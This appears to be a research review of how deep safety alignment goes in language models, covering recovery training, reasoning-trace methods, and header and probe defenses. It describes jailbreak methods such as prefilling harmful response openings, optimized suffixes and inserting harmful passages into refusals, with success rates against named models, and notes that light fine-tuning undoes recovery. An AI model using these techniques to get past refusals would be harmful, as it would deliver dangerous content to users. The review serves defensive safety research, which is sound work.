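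Importance weights matter when a model has to accept errors on some examples to do better on others. A network that can label every training example correctly doesn't have to make this tradeoff. Penalizing large parameters (L2 regularization) restored some of the effect of weighting, but dropout, another form of regularization, did not. Removing examples of one class did change the networks' predictions.

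Byrd and Lipton also found that the weights' effect faded when they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognize paraphrases. With the most extreme weights, however, the predictions took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, and developers typically fine-tune BERT for only three or four. Safety fine-tuning is also usually short, so weights would probably still have some effect when it stops. That effect would fade sooner on refusals drawn from a few fixed templates, which a model can learn almost perfectly, than on varied reasoning traces, where many next tokens are plausible.

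### Two replies

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the loss function rather than the size of the network. Let z be the margin by which a classifier favors the correct label. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the penalty for a large margin is close to e^{−z}. A weight of 256 makes it

256 · e^{−z} = e^{−(z − 5.5)},

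so the weighted example needs a margin only 5.5 larger to have the same loss as an unweighted one. Margins keep growing during training, and a fixed difference of 5.5 eventually becomes negligible. If the penalty falls as 1/z instead, the weighted example needs a margin 256 times as large, and that ratio stays the same however long training lasts.

Their experiments support this explanation. On two image datasets where some groups had few examples, weights had little effect with cross-entropy but improved accuracy with the slower-falling loss, by as much as 9% over weighted cross-entropy. Stopping training early also helped with both losses. Nobody in this line of work tested refusal, and changing a language model's loss could affect much besides refusal.

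The other reply is that a flexible model may not need weights. Gogolashvili and colleagues studied kernel ridge regression, a method that can represent anything from straight lines to very complicated functions. If the model can represent the correct function, unweighted training approaches it as data accumulate. If it can't, unweighted training approaches the best fit for the source distribution, and only correct weights lead to the best fit for the target. For example, a straight line fitted to part of a curve depends heavily on which part is used.

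A large language model can probably represent the right behavior at every depth, so refusal would fall under the case where importance weights matter least. But this result still assumes that the source covers the target. If all the training examples end at depth 50, a model that can represent the right behavior at depth 5,000 may still not learn it.

### Where weighting is useful

Weighting is most dependable for measurement, since Byrd and Lipton found its effect fading when it was used in training. Suppose a safety test has 900 short traces with a 1% failure rate and 100 long ones with a 20% failure rate. The unweighted failure rate is 2.9%. If half the traces in use are long, the weighted estimate is 10.5%. It is sound if the long test traces resemble the long traces in use.

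Giving more weight to a small number of long refusals in training can keep their influence from being negligible. In the table, there are 10,000 short refusals, and each long refusal is weighted so that the two groups count equally.

| Long examples | Weight on each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 396 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3,636 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 20,000 |

A weight of 100 gives the long examples the intended influence, but the model still trains on only 100 long traces and may memorize them. Moderate weights and few passes through the data reduce that risk. A developer could instead drop some of the short refusals. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, removing examples had a lasting effect where weighting did not. Neither method adds new traces, so once the long examples have a reasonable share of the loss, creating more of them helps more than raising their weights.

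## Does training on harmful response prefixes protect deeper positions?

Developers can teach a model to abandon a harmful answer by training it on responses that start harmfully and then turn to a refusal. This works well at the depths the training covers and partly carries over to greater depths. Developers can also get models without this training to refuse thousands of tokens into a harmful answer by inserting the marker that normally starts a new reply. This suggests the models still have the information they need to refuse but do not use it.

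### How safety recovery examples work

Qi and colleagues call these training responses safety recovery examples. They proposed them as a remedy for shallow alignment.

The dataset contained 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal written by Llama-2-7B-Chat and a harmful response written by a jailbroken copy of the same model. Each training example began with the first k tokens of the harmful response, even if that cut it off mid-sentence, and continued with the refusal. Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise k was a random whole number from 1 to 100.

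To preserve the model's usefulness, they mixed in harmless instructions x′ with the original model's own responses y′. The loss was

L(θ) = α · E[ −log π_θ(r | x, h_{≤k}) ] + (1 − α) · E[ −log π_θ(y′ | x′) ]

with α = 0.2. The first term counts only the refusal tokens, so the model learns to continue from the harmful text but not to write it. Each batch had 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones. Over ten passes through the 256 instructions, the model saw about 1,280 examples with a harmful opening, or about 13 for each value of k.

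### Attack success falls sharply at the trained depths

The table shows attack success before and after this training. The suffix attacks add optimized text to the request, and the sampling tests keep only the most harmful response from many sampling settings.

| Test | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5-token prefill | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10-token prefill | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20-token prefill | 56.1% | 3.4% |
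| 40-token prefill | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| optimized suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| optimized suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The training made the model only slightly less useful. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5% in a general test of helpfulness, and its scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding changed by at most 1.3 points.

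All the prefills in the table are shorter than 100 tokens, so they don't test depths beyond the training range, but they do test new text. The requests were new to the model, and a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the harmful openings, whereas a Llama model wrote those used in training. The 1,280 training examples cover a tiny fraction of possible harmful openings, yet the model learned to refuse after most of the new ones in the test. Training data therefore don't need to cover every state at a given depth.

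Extra refusals alone might have produced some of this improvement, since Qi and colleagues compared the new model only with the original. Lyu and colleagues controlled for this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same safety data in two ways, placing the refusal either directly after the request or after 50 tokens of the harmful response. With a 50-token prefill, attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time against the first model and 9.0% against the second, so the position of the refusals made the difference at this depth. This is a small version of the comparison between early and late refusals proposed earlier, but it used harmful answers instead of reasoning traces.

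### Protection weakens beyond the trained depth

Lyu and colleagues always used 50 harmful tokens in this training, so their tests at 75 and 100 tokens measure extrapolation. The table gives attack success by prefill length.

| Model and training | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 75 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, refusals directly after the request | 75.3% | 80.4% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
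| Llama-2-7B, refusals after 50 harmful tokens | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals after 50 harmful tokens | 1.3% | 4.2% | 20.6% | 29.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, refusals after 50 harmful tokens | 7.1% | 13.5% | 22.0% | 22.6% |

Attack success was about two to seven times as high at twice the trained depth as at the trained depth. Even so, the Llama-2 model with recovery training failed only a quarter as often as the one trained on ordinary refusals. Recovery extends past 50 tokens but becomes less reliable.

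*Any-Depth Alignment* tests much greater depths. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests, producing harmful answers that averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They prefilled other models' responses with the first d tokens of an answer and searched each model's next 50 tokens for refusal phrases. In models without recovery training, a 25-token prefill cut the refusal rate on AdvBench from nearly 100% to below 10%.

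The researchers also tested versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B with recovery training. They report a refusal rate of about 40% after 500 tokens, but their detailed results for Gemma range from 47% to 61% across four sets of harmful requests. The 40% figure may reflect the Llama model.

Whether 500 tokens counts as extrapolation depends on the length of the prefixes each model was trained on. The two models are probably the ones Xiangyu Qi, first author of the shallow alignment paper, published on Hugging Face. The paper documents training prefixes of 1 to 100 tokens for Llama. A hosting company's page, *Gemma 2 9B IT With Deeper Safety Alignment* (2024), confirms that Gemma was trained with this method but doesn't give the range of prefix lengths. *Any-Depth Alignment* says the method generally places refusals within the first hundred tokens. So 500 tokens is five times the longest training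 prefix for Llama, and probably for Gemma too.

The Gemma model refused about 90% of the time at 100 tokens and 56% on average at 500 tokens, where the untreated model refused at most 1.3% of the time. *Any-Depth Alignment* describes recovery training as merely moving the point of failure deeper. The Gemma results look more like a gradual decline than a fixed point of failure, and they suggest that some of what the model learned does not depend on depth.

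These rates are not directly comparable with those of Qi and colleagues. A model that continues with vague or harmless text has neither refused nor produced the most harmful kind of answer. The keyword search would also miss a refusal that came more than 50 tokens later or used unusual wording.

### Recovery training can be undone and does not stop every attack

Recovery training seems easy to undo. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary harmless instructions, the Gemma model's refusal rate at 100 tokens fell from about 90% to about 10%. Qi and colleagues found that their model withstood harmless fine-tuning somewhat better than the original, but they measured refusal without a prefill. Fine-tuning may weaken a model's ability to recover midway through a response more easily than its ability to refuse at the start. A developer who trains a model on harmless reasoning after recovery training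 should therefore test recovery again.

The benefit also depends on the kind of attack. On 50 AdvBench requests, recovery training cut the success rate of optimized suffixes against Gemma from 56% to 18%. It helped less against two methods that rewrite the request in readable language. The success rate rose from 92% to 94% for one and fell from 70% to 60% for the other. Optimized suffixes are usually chosen to make the model start by agreeing, which is close to the situation that recovery examples prepare it for. If a rewritten request instead keeps the model from recognizing the harm, recovery training would help less.

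Evidence on over-refusal is mixed. Gemma with recovery training refused 12.8% of harmless XSTest requests, compared with 14.0% for the original model, but *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that over-refusal increased for Llama-2.

### Do commercial models still accept prefills?

Users can prefill any open model because they control the software that generates the text, but commercial developers can block prefills. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic's API let users prefill Claude's responses. *Any-Depth Alignment* was still able to use prefills with Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, and the model's refusal rate on AdvBench fell below 25% after a 100-token prefill. These findings do not establish which interfaces accept prefills in late 2026.

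*Any-Depth Alignment* calls Claude Sonnet 4 deeply aligned but does not document which prefix lengths, if any, the model's training covered, so the Claude result also shouldn't be described as a failure to extrapolate.

Blocking prefills would prevent one method of attack, but it wouldn't test whether the model can recover. A reasoning model might still generate harmful text without a prefill, so prefill tests remain useful for measuring recovery even when users can't prefill.

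### Starting a new reply restores refusal

Chat software marks the start of each reply with a few special tokens, called the assistant header. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that inserting this header in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model refuse. The paper uses this result to build two defenses that don't change the model's parameters.

The first defense works as follows.

1. At regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the response and adds the header to it.
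2. The model writes up to 20 more tokens on this copy.
3. If they contain a refusal, the software stops the original response and shows the refusal.
4. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original response continues.

The second defense also inserts the header, but it uses a linear probe instead of generating more text. The probe classifies the response as harmful or harmless from the model's activations at one header token. The researchers trained it on about 600,000 examples, taken every 25 tokens from the first 500 tokens of many responses.

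The table shows how often each method led to a refusal or flagged the text after 500 harmful tokens, with Gemma-2-9B as the underlying model. For comparison, it also includes results from asking the model whether its previous response was harmful and from running Granite Guardian, a separate safety classifier from IBM.

| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
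| untreated model | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| recovery training | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| header, then new text | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| header, then probe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| question about its response | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% |
| Granite Guardian | 99.6% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 98.7% |

In all the open models, the probe stayed near 100% up to 2,500 tokens, which was the greatest depth tested and five times the longest response in its training data. For Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers had no access to activations, so they imitated the header with an extra assistant message. This restored refusal to at least 90% at every depth.

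A simple explanation is that a new header resets the depth to 0, just as a new message does in a long conversation. The header would then work mainly by moving the model back to a shallow position, which refusal training covers better, rather than by extending refusal to deep positions. In the experiment described earlier, restating a request from an unfamiliar format in ordinary language helped in a similar way.

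### Recognition of harm lasts longer than refusal

Gemma almost never refused after 500 harmful tokens, yet it identified its response as harmful at least 95% of the time when asked. This is good evidence that missing knowledge does not explain its failure to refuse. The header result also supports this, because the model refused there without any additional training.

The probe is weaker evidence about what the model itself recognizes. A classifier trained on 600,000 labeled examples may extract information that the model never uses. The probe may also have relied partly on writing style, which would make the task too easy. According to the paper's appendix, the harmful training responses came from a jailbroken GPT model like the one that wrote the test prefills, while the harmless ones came from other datasets.

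However, style cannot explain the whole result. When Gemma wrote the harmful text itself in response to four kinds of attack on AdvBench, the probe reduced average attack success from 76.5% to 2.0%. It also flagged only 0.4% of harmless XSTest requests. The results may not apply to subtler text, because the long test answers were openly harmful and Granite Guardian also detected nearly all of them.

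The results also depended on where the researchers read the activations. As the response grew longer, harmful and harmless responses became easier to tell apart at the header, probably because more text provides more evidence, but harder at the last ordinary token. The signal mentioned earlier that does not vary with depth therefore appears at inserted header tokens. It may not be present in the same form when the model generates its next word mid-answer, which would help explain why the model continues.

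Starting a new reply does not work equally well for every model, because a marker can restore refusal only if the model has learned to refuse after it. The text-based defense was weaker for a distilled DeepSeek model than for better-aligned ones, although the probe still flagged nearly all of that model's harmful prefills. A reasoning model also passes a marker when it moves from its trace to its answer, but in the distilled models that Yin and colleagues studied, the refusal score fell at that point.

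Fine-tuning can weaken the probe's signal too. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the probe still flagged more than 99% of 100-token prefills. But with the probe in place, the success rate of one kind of disguised request to Gemma rose from 2% before fine-tuning to 50% after 500 steps.

For a developer who controls the software, periodic checks are a practical alternative to training at every depth. A probe check takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of response length, while a separate classifier of similar size takes nearly 500 milliseconds for a 10,000-token response. The user may still see some harmful tokens before the next check, and someone who runs an open model can switch the checks off.

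### A theory of how deep to train

Qi and colleagues chose a maximum prefix of 100 tokens without a theory of how long it should be. Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) try to provide one in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*. They treat the model as a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its current state. A language model fits this description if the state includes all the text it can read.

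Their theory assumes that refusal is absorbing, meaning that a model that has begun to refuse never leaves refusal. They then ask how much training makes a refusal state nearly absorbing, with a chance of at most δ of leaving it. Each training step shifts the transition probabilities in a fixed direction, and the shift shrinks by a factor γ from one step to the next. If the learning rate is high enough, the required number of steps T satisfies

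T > log( δ(1 − γ) ) / log(γ) − 1.

In Kao and colleagues' example, a refusing model continues to refuse with probability 0.7. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives 65 steps. The example needs far fewer, because adding up its shifts brings the probability of continuing to refuse to 0.9985 after five steps. After six, the sum is 1.04, and they rescale the numbers to keep them valid as probabilities.

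A more serious problem is that training in the example leaves the probability that the model starts refusing unchanged at 0.2. The training makes refusal permanent once it begins, but a model deep in a harmful answer needs to start refusing. Safety recovery examples directly train the switch from complying to refusing.

The theory also does not give a recommended number of tokens. It selects the deepest refusal state for which the learning rate and number of steps are sufficient, but that state depends on the model's transition probabilities at each depth, which a developer would have to measure first.

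### Is refusal really absorbing?

The assumption roughly holds for some aligned models in ordinary use. When Qi and colleagues started responses from the aligned Llama-2 and Gemma models with refusal phrases, none of the responses to the 330 HEx-PHI instructions received the top harmfulness score. A developer can also make the assumption hold by ending the response after a refusal.

The assumption fails when text is inserted into the response. In Lyu and colleagues' insertion tests, adding a short harmful passage partway through a refusal led to attack success rates above 75% for both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B. Kao and colleagues define a refusal state as any state that includes the refusal token, so these responses were still in refusal states when they turned harmful. However, the tests don't show that models often leave refusal without such an insertion.

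Kao and colleagues also trained small models on 100 harmful instructions. For Gemma 2B, the average safety score was 0.35 before training, 0.42 with refusals at the start, 0.46 with the method of Qi and colleagues, and 0.61 when they rotated the order of the phrases in each example. The scores came from a language model with only 1 billion parameters, and the tests did not vary the depth of a harmful prefix, so the results provide little evidence about how deep training should go.

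### Training on the hardest position

Lyu and colleagues turned their insertion test into a training method. For each harmful request, they cut the refusal at 32 random positions and added the same 50-token harmful passage at each. They then scored every resulting state s:

Φ(s) = H(s) − R(s)

H(s) is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to continuing the harmful answer. R(s) is the same average for the most likely of four short refusals. The model most favors harm over refusal in the state with the highest score, and training then teaches it to return to the refusal from that state. Half the total loss came from harmless examples.

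The table shows attack success for Llama-2-7B-Chat after three kinds of training, with harmful passages of 50 or 100 tokens.

| Training | Inserted in a refusal, 50 | Inserted in a refusal, 100 | At the start, 50 | At the start, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refusals directly after the request | 80.4% | 85.8% | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| refusals after a harmful opening | 22.3% | 34.3% | 9.0% | 20.9% |
| worst of 32 insertions | 3.4% | 5.9% | 11.0% | 21.2% |

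Compared with training on harmful openings, training on insertions worked much better against insertions and about equally well against harmful openings. With 100-token openings, it led to a lower attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B (23.1% vs. 29.0%) and a higher one for Gemma-2-9B (29.2% vs. 22.6%). The main comparison does not include training on randomly chosen insertions, so it is unclear how much searching for the worst position contributed. It also measures only attack success, so it does not show whether the method increased over-refusal.

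In a prefill test, every token so far is harmful, so a greater depth always means a longer harmful passage. The insertion tests help separate depth from length by placing harmful passages of a fixed length at different depths. Attack success still rose with passage length, which suggests that the amount of recent harmful text matters as well as depth.

This distinction matters for reasoning models because a trace might contain 5,000 tokens of harmless analysis before it turns to a harmful plan. The model would then be deep in its response with only a few harmful tokens behind it. Recovery might be easier than after a 500-token harmful prefill, or it might be harder because the long analysis has given the model reasons to comply. Prefixes taken from harmful answers do not reproduce either situation, so training for these cases requires examples that start from reasoning.

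## Does training on flawed reasoning traces make reasoning models safer?

Models generally become safer when developers start their reasoning with a flawed opening and reward them for reaching a good answer anyway. The benefit extends to harmful requests without a flawed opening, and in most comparisons the models also refuse fewer harmless requests than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. But the openings are often only a few hundred words long, so these results provide little evidence about whether models can recover 5,000 tokens into a trace. Training on short traces that stay safe throughout also does well on standard tests, but it helps less once a trace has gone wrong.

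### Models tend to follow a flawed opening

*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* measured how strongly the opening of a reasoning trace affects the final answer. The researchers took the first 200 words of traces from a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with poor safety and had other models continue from them. On StrongREJECT, this reduced the share of safe answers from 72% to 35% for the 32-billion-parameter version of the DeepSeek model, and from 95% to 77% for Qwen3-4B, a model from a different family.

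Better openings helped the weaker models. When the 7-billion-parameter version continued from the 32-billion-parameter version's openings, its share of safe answers rose from 36% to 64%. The same openings lowered Qwen3-4B's share to 84%, probably because its own reasoning was already safer than those openings.

### Reinforcement learning from another model's mistakes

The same researchers then trained models to recover from such openings, using a method they call RECAP.

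1. A weakly aligned 7-billion-parameter model writes five traces for each harmful request. The researchers select one that a safety classifier labels unsafe, if there is one, and keep its first 500 words.
2. For harmless requests, an overcautious model writes traces that lean towards refusing.
3. During training, half of the safety-related prompts come with one of these openings. The model in training writes the rest of the trace and the answer, 16 times per prompt.
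4. A grader scores only the final answer, and training updates only the tokens that the model wrote itself.

If training starts from a flawed opening, the model no longer has to reach a harmful state by itself. In the earlier toy case, this would raise the gradient on turning back from about 0.002 to about 0.02, and the gradient would no longer shrink as harmful openings became rarer. The model still has to turn back occasionally by chance for training to reinforce it. If it does so 2% of the time, about 28% of groups of 16 responses contain at least one response that turns back.

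The training set had 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 math problems without flawed openings. The table shows results for the distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

| Training | StrongREJECT, safe | The same after a flawed opening, safe | WildJailbreak, safe | XSTest, helpful | MATH-500, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 57.8% | 45.1% | 24.4% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
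| supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 57.5% | 71.6% | 80.0% | 81.9% |
| ordinary reinforcement learning | 96.8% | 79.2% | 72.9% | 78.0% | 82.2% |
| RECAP | 99.7% | 98.7% | 88.8% | 91.9% | 83.6% |

All three methods used the same prompts, so comparing RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning is a fair test of the effect of training on flawed openings. On a 14-billion-parameter model, both scored 99.0% on StrongREJECT, but after a flawed opening RECAP scored 98.1% and ordinary reinforcement learning scored 80.5%.

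The flaw itself seems to matter. Training with safe openings instead made the model do worse than training with none, probably because it could earn the reward just by continuing them. Using flawed openings for every harmful request also worked less well than using them for half, because it gave the model no practice at starting safely.

### How deep does this training go?

A 500-word opening is roughly 670 tokens long, at about 0.75 words per token. The model writes the rest of the trace, so training also covers later positions. The researchers tried openings of 100 to 700 words. Safety generally improved up to 500 words, but at 700 both safety and helpfulness declined. They suggest the model had begun to rely too much on the text it was given.

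The main recovery test probably used shorter openings than the training did. The original Llama model scored exactly the same on it as in the earlier experiment with 200-word openings, which suggests that this test also used 200 words.

In one of two more demanding tests, the same flawed opening appeared up to three times in a single response. After the third, 97% of the RECAP model's answers were safe, compared with 70% for the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The response was much longer by then, but it included the model's own earlier recoveries, which probably made the next one easier.

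The other test replaced the whole trace with a flawed one, so the model could recover only in its answer. The RECAP model still answered safely 98% of the time, compared with 70% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Some distilled models lose their tendency to refuse just as they finish reasoning, and RECAP evidently helps at that point too, even though its training always let the model continue the trace before answering.

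The model's recovery did not depend on noticing where the inserted text ended. Only 31% of its first self-corrections came in the first quarter of what it wrote after the inserted text, and 12% came in the last quarter. On WildJailbreak, where the researchers inserted nothing, 74% of the RECAP model's traces contained self-correction, compared with 44% for the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

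### Reinforcement learning from the model's own mistakes

RECAP takes its openings from another model before training, so they may look less and less like the trained model's own mistakes as it improves. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead collects the model's mistakes during training. A monitoring model labels each token of a trace as safe or unsafe. If any two consecutive tokens are labelled unsafe, the software cuts the trace at the first unsafe token and stores the opening. Later training starts from the stored openings, and new ones replace the oldest.

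Like DAgger, this method trains the model on states it reaches on its own, but no expert supplies the right continuation. The model has to find that continuation itself and earns a reward only if the final answer is safe.

The table shows the share of safe answers on disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak.

| Model | Original | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
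| distilled Qwen, 7B | 48.1% | 70.5% | 74.9% | 91.3% |
| distilled Llama, 8B | 48.8% | 87.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.0% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 95.1% |

Self-ReSET did best on all three models. The models trained with it answered 96% to 98% of harmless XSTest requests, and their mathematics scores stayed at or above their original level. On openly harmful requests, it had little or no advantage for the two distilled models.

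These results support using the model's own mistakes, but other differences between the methods may also have contributed. Self-ReSET cuts each trace where the problem begins, whereas RECAP's openings have a fixed length. Self-ReSET also trains on an opening before any ordinary prompt whenever its store contains one, so the model may spend more of its training on recovery.

The two papers also report different results for RECAP on Qwen3 models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found no benefit over ordinary reinforcement learning on the 8-billion-parameter model. The RECAP paper reports an improvement of about 10 percentage points on WildJailbreak with the 4-billion-parameter model. The models, training data and grading all differed, so the reason for the different results is unclear.

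Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested Self-ReSET on unsafe openings of several lengths and report that recovery remained stable across them. This is encouraging, but it may not show that recovery extends to lengths unseen in training. The stored openings end wherever the model went wrong, so training may already have covered the lengths tested.

A harder test used traces that gradually made a harmful request look less serious. The distilled Qwen model answered safely in 23.5% of cases after Self-ReSET and 2% after RECAP. For the distilled Llama model, the figures were 37% and 10.5%. Self-ReSET helped considerably, but both models still failed most of the time, perhaps because they didn't recognize the reasoning as harmful.

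### Supervised examples that go wrong and then correct themselves

Developers can also train a model on reasoning traces that contain a mistake and its correction. In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) have a stronger model insert two passages into a safe trace. The first begins to justify the harmful request, and the second identifies the mistake, after which the original safe reasoning resumes. For harmless requests, the inserted mistake is an unnecessary worry about safety. The dataset has 800 examples with harmful requests and 200 with harmless ones.

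The researchers tested recovery on 150 traces that began safely and then turned towards compliance. The table shows results for the distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. RealSafe and STAR-1 train on reasoning that stays safe throughout.

| Training data | Examples | Attack success after a flawed trace | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 74.7% | 16.8% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 54.7% | 42.0% |
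| SafeChain | 1,000 | 44.0% | 28.8% |
| RealSafe | 15,000 | 14.7% | 66.4% |
| AdvChain | 1,000 | 9.3% | 18.0% |

AdvChain had the lowest attack success rate and hardly increased over-refusal. Its mathematics and coding scores changed little, though it lost about two points on the hardest mathematics test. RealSafe, which was trained on traces without corrected mistakes, had a similar attack success rate but refused two thirds of the harmless requests.

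The test probably favors AdvChain, because a stronger model created its flawed traces in much the same way as the training examples. The low over-refusal may also be partly due to the harmless requests in the dataset, whether or not their traces contained corrected mistakes. The paper does not report how many tokens into a trace the mistakes occur, so we cannot compare their depth in training and testing.

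AdvChain also differs from RECAP in that its loss covers the whole trace, so the model learns to write the harmful passage as well as the correction. RECAP and the safety recovery examples used for ordinary responses leave the flawed text out of the loss. A model trained with AdvChain might therefore start to justify harmful requests more often, even if it usually corrects itself. Tests that grade only the final answer would miss such an increase.

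Zhu, Wu and colleagues motivate the method with what they call a snowball effect. They scored each step of a trace from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful) and found that the average rose from below 1.5 to above 4. However, they had selected traces that began safely and led to harmful answers, so some rise was inevitable. The result shows how such failures develop, but it doesn't measure how often they occur.

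### Preference training on individual steps

Preference training usually compares complete responses, which may share a long correct opening and differ only after a mistake. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes a more targeted method from mathematics, Step-DPO. It finds the first wrong step in a solution and trains the model to prefer a correct step at that point. If s is the request plus the correct steps so far, a⁺ the better next step and a⁻ the worse one, the usual preference loss becomes

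−log σ( β · [ log( π_θ(a⁺ | s) / π_ref(a⁺ | s) ) − log( π_θ(a⁻ | s) / π_ref(a⁻ | s) ) ] ).

Here π_ref is the model before this training, and β controls how far the new model may move from it. The loss applies at whatever depth the mistake occurs, so it can train the model at deep positions without long stretches of irrelevant text.

This still teaches the model only how to avoid the first mistake, not how to recover from it, because s contains only correct steps. For refusal, a developer could include some harmful reasoning in s, then train the model to prefer a step that abandons the plan over one that continues it.

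Backtracking, an earlier safety method, comes closer to this. It combines supervised fine-tuning with preference training to teach a model to write a special reset token and start again. The RECAP researchers tested it on the distilled Llama model. After a flawed opening, 67.5% of its answers were safe, compared with 79.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning. It was helpful on only 75% of harmless XSTest requests, and its score on a hard mathematics test fell from 70% to 60%, a drop of three problems out of 30. A single comparison can't show that preference training is unsuitable, especially as Backtracking restarts the response instead of correcting it midway.

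### Training on traces that stay safe

The main alternative is to train on whole traces that handle the request well from the start. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced an influential version, deliberative alignment, in 2024. A model first writes traces with a safety policy in its prompt. Fine-tuning then teaches it to reason the same way without seeing the policy, and reinforcement learning follows. STAR-1 adapts the first part of this approach, using a larger teacher model.

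Such data cover positions late in a reasoning trace, but only when the earlier reasoning is sound. In the RECAP paper's tests, the distilled Llama model trained on STAR-1 gave safe answers 77.0% of the time normally and 59.4% of the time after a flawed opening.

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of safety data on four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each dataset had 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests and 100 responses to harmless ones. The table averages the results over the four models. The paper doesn't state the unit of length, but it is probably tokens, because the fixed reply with no reasoning has about ten words and a listed length of 17.

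| Reasoning in the safety data | Average length | Attack success | Over-refusal | Mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no safety training | n/a | 58.8% | 2.0% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1's usual reasoning | 566 | 40.8% | 1.9% | 64.0% |
| with a reminder about risks | 435 | 11.5% | 5.5% | 65.1% |
| with firmer instructions to refuse | 397 | 5.7% | 7.5% | 62.7% |
| short | 155 | 6.8% | 6.9% | 63.7% |
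| checklist of harm categories | 176 | 4.2% | 9.4% | 64.1% |
| none | 17 | 31.5% | 4.8% | 56.0% |

Short traces worked about as well as longer ones, so safety data don't need long traces to improve these scores. But each attack test used only 50 requests. The tests also began at the prompt, so they could not show whether a model trained on 155-token examples would recover after 2,000 tokens of bad reasoning.

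The data in the last row comes closest to ordinary refusal training. Training on it left attack success unchanged at 63.3% for the distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Zhang, Loye and colleagues explain that a model trained this way leaves its trace empty when it recognizes harm, but may reason as usual and comply when it doesn't. We would expect this if training covered only an immediate refusal. On Qwen3-14B, the same data reduced attack success to 1.3%, but the model's coding score fell from 63.9% to 25.9%.

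*RAPO* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why more safety reasoning might help. In its simplified model, a refusal signal of initial strength δ, where 1 means full refusal, grows after t reasoning steps about the harm to

δ + η · t · (1 − δ),

where η is the effect of one step. Steps about anything else add nothing. In this model, a short trace that addresses the harm directly can work as well as a long one that mostly discusses the task. The formula can't hold for long traces, however, because the signal would eventually exceed 1.

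The quality of the reasoning mattered more than its length. In its usual traces, DeepSeek-R1 often refused the harmful part of a request but hesitated over the rest, such as whether to play the character the user had requested. In a separate test on the 7-billion-parameter model, removing traces like these lowered attack success from 45% to 21%. Filtering out only the other kinds of risky reasoning did not help.

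This result seems to conflict with the benefits of flawed openings. The likely explanation is that fine-tuning on a hesitant trace teaches the model to hesitate, whereas RECAP and Self-ReSET do not train the model to write the flawed text. AdvChain does train the model to write mistakes, but it follows them with an explicit correction.

### Safe traces from the model itself

Safe traces from a teacher model can still differ from how the student reasons. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) have the student write its own traces instead. For harmful requests, they tell the student that the request is harmful and that it should refuse, keep the responses that a safety classifier accepts, and fine-tune the student on them without that instruction. For harmless requests, they use the student's normal responses.

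They justify this with an identity about KL divergence. Let p be the original model, α the probability that the classifier accepts one of its responses, and p⁺ the distribution of its accepted responses. For any training distribution r that contains only accepted responses,

KL(r‖p) = −log α + KL(r‖p⁺).

The first term is the same for every source of data, and the second is zero only if r = p⁺, so training on the model's own safe responses requires the smallest change. The added instruction shifts r somewhat away from p⁺, but without it the model may produce few safe responses to harmful requests. The identity measures how much the model must change, not whether it becomes safe or learns to recover.

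On Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe reduced harmful responses to WildJailbreak from 38.4% to 7.4%, while STAR-1 reduced them only to 29.3%. ThinkSafe also raised over-refusal on XSTest from 0.4% to 1.2% and the average reasoning score from 76.1% to 78.4%. On the distilled Llama model, STAR-1 improved safety more than ThinkSafe did but lowered the reasoning score more. In another test, Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points in reasoning after training on safety data from a distilled DeepSeek model of similar size, so the source of the traces can greatly affect reasoning ability.

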